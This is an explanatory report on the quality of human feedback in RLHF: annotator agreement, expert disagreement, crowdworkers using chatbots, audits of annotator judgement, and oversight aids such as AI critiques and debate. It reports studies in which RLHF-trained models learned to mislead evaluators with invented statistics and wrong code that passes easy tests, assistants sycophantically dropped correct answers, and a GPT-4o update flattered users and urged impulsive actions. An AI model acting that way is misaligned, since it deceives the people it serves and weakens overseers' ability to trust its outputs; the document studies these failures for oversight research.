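Stiennon and colleagues tried voting on part of their data. One annotator's choice matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators matched it 77% of the time. The second figure is close to the 78% that the voting calculation predicts if everyone, including the researchers, is right 83% of the time and makes errors independently. If people had agreed on the clear cases and guessed on the rest, three votes would have matched the researchers no more often than one.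 Much of the disagreement in this project therefore seems to have been random error.

They still collected only one vote for most comparisons, as InstructGPT's developers later did, so that annotators could cover more of them. The reward model also averages out some of the errors. Suppose 95% of people would prefer summary A to summary B if they judged carefully, and that annotators press the wrong key 16% of the time. About 81% of the recorded votes (0.95 × 84% + 0.05 × 16%) would then favour A. The reward model learns a smaller gap than it should but still scores A higher.

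Voting is most useful when a single decision matters, as in a final test of whether a model is safe to release, but it takes a lot of annotator time when each comparison is slow. If comparing two one-day software tasks takes 1.6 hours, as assumed earlier, nine votes take more than 14 hours.

Neither voting nor the reward model's averaging corrects errors that annotators share. Anthropic's crowdworkers were told to reward honest answers, yet Bai and colleagues report that they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Clicking a link would have exposed the problem, but few people seem to have done so. If 70% of annotators prefer an answer because of its fake links, a majority vote of 100 annotators will almost certainly choose that answer. The agreement rate would not reveal the error, since two annotators would agree 58% of the time whether the 70% were right or wrong.

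An outside check can find such errors, for example by testing the links, comparing a summary with its source, or having a specialist work through a sample slowly. If the careful answers mostly differ from the majority's in the same direction, the annotators share an error, and adding more annotators will not fix it.

### Closer work with fewer annotators

The best-known attempt to improve annotation followed the GPT-2 summary experiment, where annotators had rewarded copied text. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor data quality had probably been the limiting factor. Several of them then worked with Stiennon on the next project, where they collected comparisons in large batches and kept in close contact with the annotators.

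The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators and discussed their disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger team. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw the researchers' choice and the reason for it. The researchers kept the annotators who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

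Before seeing the original post, annotators wrote down what they thought each summary meant. Someone who has already read the post fills in gaps without noticing, so this step revealed ambiguities that would have confused a reader who had only the summary. Annotators then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

Throughout the project, the researchers answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and occasionally made video calls to discuss disagreements. They showed annotators cases where their judgments had differed from others' and dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which removed one reason to rush.

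Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a set of summaries that both had judged, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the annotators probably agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many of their disagreements were probably oversights or differences that discussion could resolve, though discussion can also lead people to agree on the same mistake.

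It is hard to say how much the closer supervision contributed to the quality of the summaries, because the researchers also used larger models and changed the training method. The supervision also took a lot of the researchers' own time.

Leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement did not help, and including low-confidence choices was better than omitting them. A choice that is right 65% of the time still gives a reward model some useful information. Training annotators therefore seems more useful than filtering their answers afterwards, at least when most of the error is random.

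*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training safer language models, also benefited from close supervision. Seventy full-time annotators worked with the research team for two months, and for part of that time the two groups talked almost every day. Agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Part of the gain came from better criteria. People had disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful and how an assistant should discuss topics such as gun control, and the researchers realised that their definition of harm had been too simple.

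Anthropic took the opposite approach in 2022. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing rather than their agreement with the researchers. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But the crowd was small early in the project, when about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Agreement was lower than in the summary project, but the resulting assistant still improved considerably, so high agreement is evidently not necessary for useful training.

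### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

Hiring experts does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 of language models' answers to invented messages about mental health problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages.

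The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and practising on examples. They then worked separately, without knowing which model had written each answer. Each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including potential harm, correctness and empathy, for a total of 8,640 ratings.

The researchers measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from random error. Researchers usually call reliability below 0.40 poor. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for single ratings and from 0.223 to 0.556 for the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings.

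Raters disagreed most on answers where mistakes could do the most harm. Ratings typically differed from the average of the three ratings by about 0.6 points for answers that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 points for answers about ADHD.

Reliability was lowest for ratings of how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI system can do. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict. One of them, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

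Interviews afterwards explained the pattern. Expert C gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested seeking professional help. More generally, A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, while C put most weight on cultural context. The third psychiatrist, Expert B, worried that a safe but cold answer might drive someone away from help.

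Each expert's view is reasonable, but averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3 that represents neither view. Jafari and colleagues conclude that this disagreement comes from different clinical philosophies and that neither more raters nor better measurement would resolve it.

Their evidence is strong on the question about limits but less conclusive about training on comparisons. Some of the disagreement arose because one rater was stricter than another, but a rater who marks every answer two points lower can still choose the same answer from each pair. The psychiatrists did not compare answers directly, so the study cannot show how often their choices would have differed. Expert C's scores suggest a problem with comparisons too, because someone who gives 92% of answers the same mark for a quality has little basis for choosing between them on that quality. Three people are also too few to show how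 psychiatrists in general would disagree.

Longer training might have raised agreement, as it did for *BeaverTails*. But if Expert C had simply learned to apply Expert A's standard, the higher agreement would not have shown that Expert A was right.

### When disagreement is noise and when it is information

Whether a developer should try to remove disagreement depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may be an *extension* of the designers, applying the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide *evidence* about something the designers don't know. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the people it will affect.

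| Role of the annotators | Whom to hire | What disagreement means | How to combine choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Noise | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Mostly noise | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Information about how opinion divides | Keep the percentages |
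| Authority | A random, representative group | A real difference to settle fairly | By a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Agreement between qualified people is a useful check on whether a medicine's dose is correct, and the voting calculation applies, because the answer is a matter of fact. But whether a word is offensive depends on what a community thinks. If 30% of people find it offensive, labelling it "not offensive" discards the 70–30 split that the developer was trying to learn.

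Coyne places InstructGPT and both summary projects in the first group. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so selecting contractors who agreed with them was consistent with that aim. If a developer claimed that its annotators spoke for the public, the same selection would undermine the claim by excluding members of the public who disagreed with the company. Stiennon and colleagues also warned against treating researchers' choices as the gold standard for tasks on which people hold different values.

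Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence because the crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Such open-ended instructions may leave annotators unsure whether to follow company policy, their own judgement or public opinion. Coyne suggests this confusion partly explains why agreement between annotators is often low. A developer can test this by stating in the question whose standard applies, then measuring agreement again.

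In the psychiatrists' dispute, whether an answer makes suicide more likely is a question of fact, though very hard to settle from a single message. But whether a chatbot must always say it is an AI is largely a question of policy, so the developer could decide it and put the rule in the instructions, or ask a representative group to decide. Either would give the reward model a consistent target, which averaging A's and C's ratings does not.

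Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing the right kind of annotator for each. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict. *Safe RLHF* shows that separating two qualities is at least practical.

Disagreement can be useful even when there is only one standard, because a nine-to-one split suggests a wider gap in quality than a six-to-four split. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by a sign of how strong the preference is, such as agreement or how quickly people answered, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the stronger ones. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. With real annotators, using agreement requires several votes on each comparison, which could easily cost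 more than the method saves.

### Annotators who use chatbots

All of these calculations assume that the choices come from people. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 about crowdworkers who use language models to do their tasks. Of 100 respondents who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed this, including 60% of those with more than five years' experience.

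This measures how many researchers noticed the practice. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite two estimates of how many workers do it. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text in 2023. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that 34% of participants on Prolific, a site for recruiting people for studies, admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers who completed the new survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

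Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions, usually by warning workers or adding questions to check their attention. The most common signs were writing that sounded like a chatbot's and suspiciously fast completion. After finding such answers, 57% excluded at least some of them, and 14% kept some without marking them.

These figures concern written answers. Nobody seems to have measured chatbot use as carefully for comparisons, where it would be harder to detect because a click has no writing style. Unusual speed may still be a sign of it, but a worker can paste two answers into a chatbot and wait a plausible time before clicking. Easy items with known answers won't help much either, since a good chatbot will get them right.

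Chatbot use by annotators can make the data look more reliable. Suppose annotators are right 84% of the time, with independent errors, and agree 72.6% of the time. Then suppose a third of them start copying the choices of one chatbot that is also right 84% of the time. In one of every nine pairs of annotators, both will be copying the chatbot, so they will always agree. The overall agreement rate rises to about 76%, although accuracy has not changed. Some errors that were independent are now shared, and voting cannot remove shared errors.

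A developer can check whether annotators are copying chatbots by giving the repeated comparisons to several popular ones. If an annotator keeps making the same mistakes as one chatbot, particularly on items that other people get right, the annotator may be copying it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same things can mislead both people and chatbots. Hourly pay and regular conversations about difficult cases, as in the summary project, reduce the temptation to copy. The conversations help because someone who has not read the answers will find it hard to explain a choice.

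## Testing whether annotators can still recognise the better answer

Comparisons are only useful if annotators can tell which output is better. Many people who couldn't steer a simulated robot through a backflip can recognise one, and RLHF relies on this difference. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If that is right, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves.

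Some tasks fit the assumption very well. Finding the prime factors of a huge number can take months of computing, but checking them takes a single multiplication. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception. If a system answers "yes" when asked whether a bridge will hold, an annotator can only check the answer by working it out independently. They argue that the assumption applies again if the system must also explain its answer, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

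This argument holds only if annotators can recognise wrong explanations as wrong. Even when judging an answer is easier than producing one, it can take more time than an annotator has. For example, a program is correct only if it works for every input, but a reviewer who tries five inputs will find only the faults that those five trigger.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong outputs harder to recognise. They used two tasks with known correct answers.

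In the question-answering task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Annotators saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Annotators had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

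The researchers tried two reward models for question answering. One was trained on 8,525 human judgements of similar arguments. The other was trained on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask questions and compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. People in a pilot study had judged programs mostly by writing simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the substitute gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 to all others.

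Human annotators made the final judgements in every setting. Wen and colleagues hired 45 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, and 20 students who knew Python well. After a trial, they dismissed people who were careless, agreed with everything or submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's, leaving 35 readers and 10 programmers. For each task, these annotators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which were which. Nobody saw the same question twice, and annotators earned more for correct judgements.

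Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but annotators approved more outputs in all of them. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that annotators accept as correct.

| Setting | Change in approval | Annotators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
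| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These figures also reveal where the extra approvals went. An annotator can err by approving a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. If correctness did not change at all, approvals of wrong outputs must have risen by half the sum of the increases in approval and in error:

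programming: (14.3 + 14.4) / 2 ≈ 14.4 points

Almost all the additional approvals therefore went to wrong programs. With the first reward model for questions, the same calculation gives 10.8 points more approvals of wrong answers and 4.8 points fewer approvals of correct ones. Annotators in that setting were wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote would probably have made the results worse.

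The annotators' comments help explain this. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments stayed consistent and included invented statistics or well-chosen quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. Wrong programs generated before RLHF typically failed the first test an annotator wrote. Wrong programs generated after RLHF could pass all of the three to five tests an annotator wrote, and they were harder to read, so annotators depended more on the tests. In one case, annotators caught a wrong program that passed 58.3% of the official tests but accepted one that passed only 26.8%.

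This can all happen without the model intending to deceive. Training rewards outputs that seem right, which makes them more common whether or not they are right.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem. The control is cleaner for programming, where annotators also became better at knowing how confident to be. For questions, nothing in the reward encouraged good arguments, so annotators often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. Approval rose only slightly or fell in this experiment, so anyone relying on it would have missed the improvement in correctness.

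### Objections to the experiment

Both models had only 7 billion parameters. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but might also be better at making its remaining mistakes look right. The experiment can't show which effect is larger in current systems.

The time limits are a more serious objection. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Annotators had three minutes, so they had to skim and rely heavily on the model's argument. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The programmers had 600 seconds per program and spent 540 on those written before RLHF and 558 on those written after. A drop in effort therefore doesn't explain the extra errors, but a shortage of time might. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or the annotators' expertise, though they suggest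 studying more and less capable annotators.

That result is also less surprising because training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and annotators then judged the programs with easy tests. Still, this substitute reward matched people's judgements nearly as well as people matched each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. The question-answering results are better evidence because both reward models learned from real human judgements. The false positive rate also rose more in question answering than in programming.

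The false positive rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves only about 100 questions per setting. The margin of error on each increase is therefore about 13 points, so the increases are probably real but their size is uncertain. Between 71% and 90% of annotators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the increases did not come from just a few gullible annotators.

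Annotators in this study also judged one output at a time. In most RLHF projects they compare two, and seeing a good answer next to a bad one may make the bad one's faults easier to notice. AI debate is based on showing people an argument for each side.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, published that November, still calls this experiment the closest earlier result to its own work on invented references. It points out that someone has to check the sources to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that projects collecting preferences tend to skip this expensive step. Anthropic's crowdworkers made that mistake in 2022 when they preferred answers with dead links.

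The experiment is good evidence that standard RLHF can make people worse at spotting errors. It provides little evidence about how large the effect is with today's models, or with annotators who have hours instead of minutes.

### The preference for agreeable answers

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked. A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

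To see whether annotators had rewarded such behaviour, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model then predicted the annotators' choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

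Training can turn a small preference like this into a large change in behaviour, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start from the balance between reward and penalty described earlier for DPO, where β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the initial model. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores *g* points higher than every answer that corrects it. The best policy then has:

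odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(g / β)

Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a reward gap of about 0.4. Suppose also that the initial model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. If β is 1, the odds rise to 0.375, and the model agrees 27% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to about 14, and the model agrees 94% of the time.

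Real scores vary from answer to answer, so the effect is usually less clear-cut. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result: agreement increases when the average of exp(r / β) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to meet this condition. However, if the initial model never agrees with a false belief, there is no agreement to amplify. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its initial level.

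People can reward an answer that supports a false belief even if they do not hold that belief. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to users who had stated one of 266 common misconceptions. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by telling a model to write convincing sycophantic answers and picking the best of 4,096 for each misconception.

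The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human comparisons, had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher than the truthful explanation 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Asking for explanations may help less than Leike and colleagues hoped, since a persuasive false explanation can score higher than a true statement without an explanation.

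Sycophancy may also come from sources other than human comparisons. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five open families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from comparisons, so either could be responsible.

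In most of these studies, the researchers also decide for themselves which replies count as sycophantic. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise the field for not testing how people perceive the replies. Dropping a correct answer is clearly a fault, but users and researchers may disagree about whether a warm reply is flattery.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

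On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI explained, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

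Flattery is harder to notice for a user who clicks thumbs-up than for a hired annotator, because the user is the one being flattered. The user also clicks before acting on any advice.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release missed the problem, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode. Some human testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but they had been told to look at tone and style. OpenAI released the update because it had done well in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

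Users' immediate approval had therefore helped both to train the model and to justify releasing it. A test that relies on the same kind of judgement as the training is poorly suited to finding flaws in that judgement. This account comes mainly from OpenAI, and the update changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

### When the experts are wrong

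Specialists with plenty of time make fewer mistakes, but they still make some. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, who also supplied the answers. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with internet access.

The model's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then rechecked those answers with the physicists who had contributed the problems. In each case, the physicist's own solution contained a subtle error, and the model's answer was right once the physicist had corrected it. These physicists were experts judging problems in their own field that they had chosen and already solved.

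Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 cases from six collections of test questions in which a model had apparently given a wrong answer:

| Cause of the apparent error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer, or a flawed or ambiguous question | 194 | 63% |
| Correct answer that the grading software rejected | 95 | 31% |
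| Real mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

In one case, the software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it. In another, the question left out a convention that changed the correct energy by a factor of four. The 194 cases therefore include badly written questions as well as wrong answers by experts. The shares also don't apply to physics tests in general, because the reviewers mostly looked at questions where every attempt by one strong model was marked wrong.

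As models improve, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. A model that is right 60% of the time is right in only about 7% of its disagreements with the key, but for a model that is right 98% of the time, the figure is about 71%. Training the more accurate model on this key would therefore penalise correct answers in most disagreements.

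Rechecking only the disagreements leaves another gap. If the expert and the model make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody looks again.

Experts can still recognise each other's work in some fields. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business specialists wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. For 33 of these, the question's writer also wrote an answer. Two other specialists then ranked it against answers from six leading AI models, without knowing which was which. They put the human answer first 74% of the time.

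That result is somewhat biased towards the human answers. The specialists had rewritten their questions or criteria, about 30 times on average, until an AI model met no more than 60% of the criteria. They also knew those criteria when they wrote their own answers. There was no independent way to check which advice would have worked. Specialists took about five hours to judge each set of six AI answers, yet two specialists' rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.34, meaning they agreed on the order of about 67% of pairs. Many crowdworkers agree at least as often on ordinary chatbot replies, though these answers were much longer and harder to judge.

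### An audit of annotators' judgement

A developer can measure whether annotators still recognise good work by giving them outputs whose correctness is already known. This test extends Wen and colleagues' design by also varying the annotators' expertise and how much time they have.

The auditor first chooses questions that resemble the developer's real tasks but have answers that someone can establish reliably, for example by running thorough tests or having specialists work without a time limit. Two specialists should solve each problem independently, and the auditor should recheck a sample of the cases where the model's answer matches the reference answer as well as those where it doesn't.

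The auditor then collects answers to these questions from the policy before and after RLHF. To compare false positive rates fairly, the wrong outputs should come from questions that both versions got wrong. Otherwise the later version's errors may look harder to spot only because they come from harder questions. Annotators should also see a similar number of correct outputs, with all the outputs mixed in random order and no indication of which version produced each one.

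Next, the auditor randomly assigns the outputs to four conditions: the usual annotators or specialists, each with either the usual time limit or much more time. Everyone gets the same tools, since an annotator who can run a program has an advantage over one who can only read it. Nobody judges the same question twice.

The auditor calculates the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that annotators accept, for each condition and each version of the policy. The auditor also needs the share of correct outputs they accept, because annotators who reject everything have a false positive rate of zero. Suppose that with more time, annotators accept 30% of wrong outputs instead of 65%, but also accept only 35% of correct ones instead of 70%. The gap between the two rates is five points in both cases, so the annotators have become more suspicious but no better at telling correct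 outputs from wrong ones.

If annotators accept correct outputs about as often after RLHF as before, their false positive rates after RLHF could follow one of these patterns. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Usual annotators, usual time | Usual annotators, more time | Specialists, usual time | Specialists, more time | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20% | 55% | 15% | Too little time |
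| 65% | 62% | 25% | 20% | Too little expertise |
| 65% | 60% | 58% | 20% | Too little of both |
| 65% | 63% | 62% | 60% | The work is beyond everyone tested |

In the first pattern, the usual annotators can recognise the better answer but need more time for each comparison. In the second, longer time limits would waste money because these annotators don't know what to look for. Testing several limits is worthwhile because an error rate that is still falling at one hour may fall further at two, but probably won't if it has already levelled off.

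Comparing these results with annotators' judgements of outputs from before RLHF shows what training has changed. If annotators already accepted 65% of wrong outputs before RLHF, the task was too hard from the start, but if they accepted 40%, RLHF has made errors more convincing. The most hopeful result would be that annotators accept more wrong outputs after RLHF under the usual time limit, but not when they have more time. The policy's errors would then be convincing only when annotators have little time to check them.

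Most developers can afford such an audit. Detecting a change from 40% to 60% takes about 95 wrong outputs in each group, while a change from 45% to 55% takes about 390. Two versions of the policy and four conditions make eight groups, so with 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs in each, annotators make 1,600 judgements. If the usual time limit is ten minutes and the longer one is an hour, the judgements take at most about 930 hours, a little under half a person-year.

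The audit covers only tasks where someone can establish the correct answer, and annotators may do worse on other tasks. If specialists with plenty of time keep accepting wrong outputs, allowing more time or hiring more specialists will not make the comparisons reliable. The developer then has to give annotators better help or find a reward that depends less on their judgement.

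## Helping annotators judge answers beyond their own ability

When annotators can no longer tell which answer is better, developers can give them help, such as an AI assistant that points out mistakes or two AI assistants that argue opposite sides. Researchers call this *scalable oversight*. Developers can also accept that some labels will be wrong and rely on a capable model to learn what the annotators intended without copying their mistakes. Researchers have tested both ideas mainly on questions with known answers, because they need those answers to check whether the judgements improved.

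### AI-written critiques

Finding a bug in a program can take an hour, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out is usually much quicker. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried model critiques on programs that ChatGPT had written.

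CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with them. To create its training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and CriticGPT was trained with RLHF on these rankings.

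These annotators had an easier job than most in RLHF because they knew where the bug was and could check whether a critique mentioned it. They agreed with each other more often about that than about whether a critique was thorough or petty.

Contractors who reviewed programs without help had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

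The researchers also tested critiques of mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unaided human ones 63% of the time, and preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT 60% of the time. People in these teams started from CriticGPT's comments and often deleted some but seldom added any, so they mainly filtered out false alarms. The teams raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone but more than people working alone.

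A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques per program and picked the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each problem listed. A larger bonus leads to longer critiques. The researchers do not know which setting would produce the best labels for RLHF.

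CriticGPT also found mistakes outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly. Comparing the two figures overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. If it had flagged half of the answers and the rest were fine, the overall share would be 12%.

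The experiment closest to an RLHF comparison was less encouraging. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem, without running the code. One solution passed its tests and the other failed. CriticGPT's critiques did not help them significantly. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team's manager, Leike (2024), calls the result "a resounding 'maybe'" because people with critiques did slightly better but the difference could be noise.

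McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but only one critique of each. The result still matters more for RLHF than the preference figures, since a critique can be thorough and pleasant to read without changing which answer an annotator picks. The researchers did not train a model on the assisted labels to see whether it wrote better code.

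OpenAI has since built a more practical reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment. Their reviewer can read a whole codebase and run the code, which lets it catch more critical bugs with fewer false alarms. It is also meant to make a comment only when this sum is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

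Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct saves 13 minutes on average (36 − 15 − 8), while one with a 30% chance wastes 11 (18 − 15 − 14). The developers accepted that leaving out unlikely comments would make the reviewer miss some bugs, because people stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong.

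Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that many of the comments were useful. However, Trębacz and colleagues measured how many bugs the reviewer misses by using bugs that people had already confirmed. They point out that this test cannot show whether the reviewer's new findings are correct, so a person has to check them. They also worry that teams will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

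Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Leike describes an OpenAI experiment on school mathematics that trained one model to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, and another to write wrong solutions that it would accept. As training continued, people given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging whether it was correct. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, people became worse at judging the solutions. But the easily checked solutions were correct considerably less often than the model was capable of.

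### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge picks one. A judge working alone might miss a false claim, but the opposing copy can strengthen its case by pointing it out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

Each question concerned a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. They could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation appeared in it. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. These judges made 953 judgements in the final test. Some were in a comparison condition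 called *consultancy*, where a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% |
| Consultancy | 78% |
| Debate | 88% |
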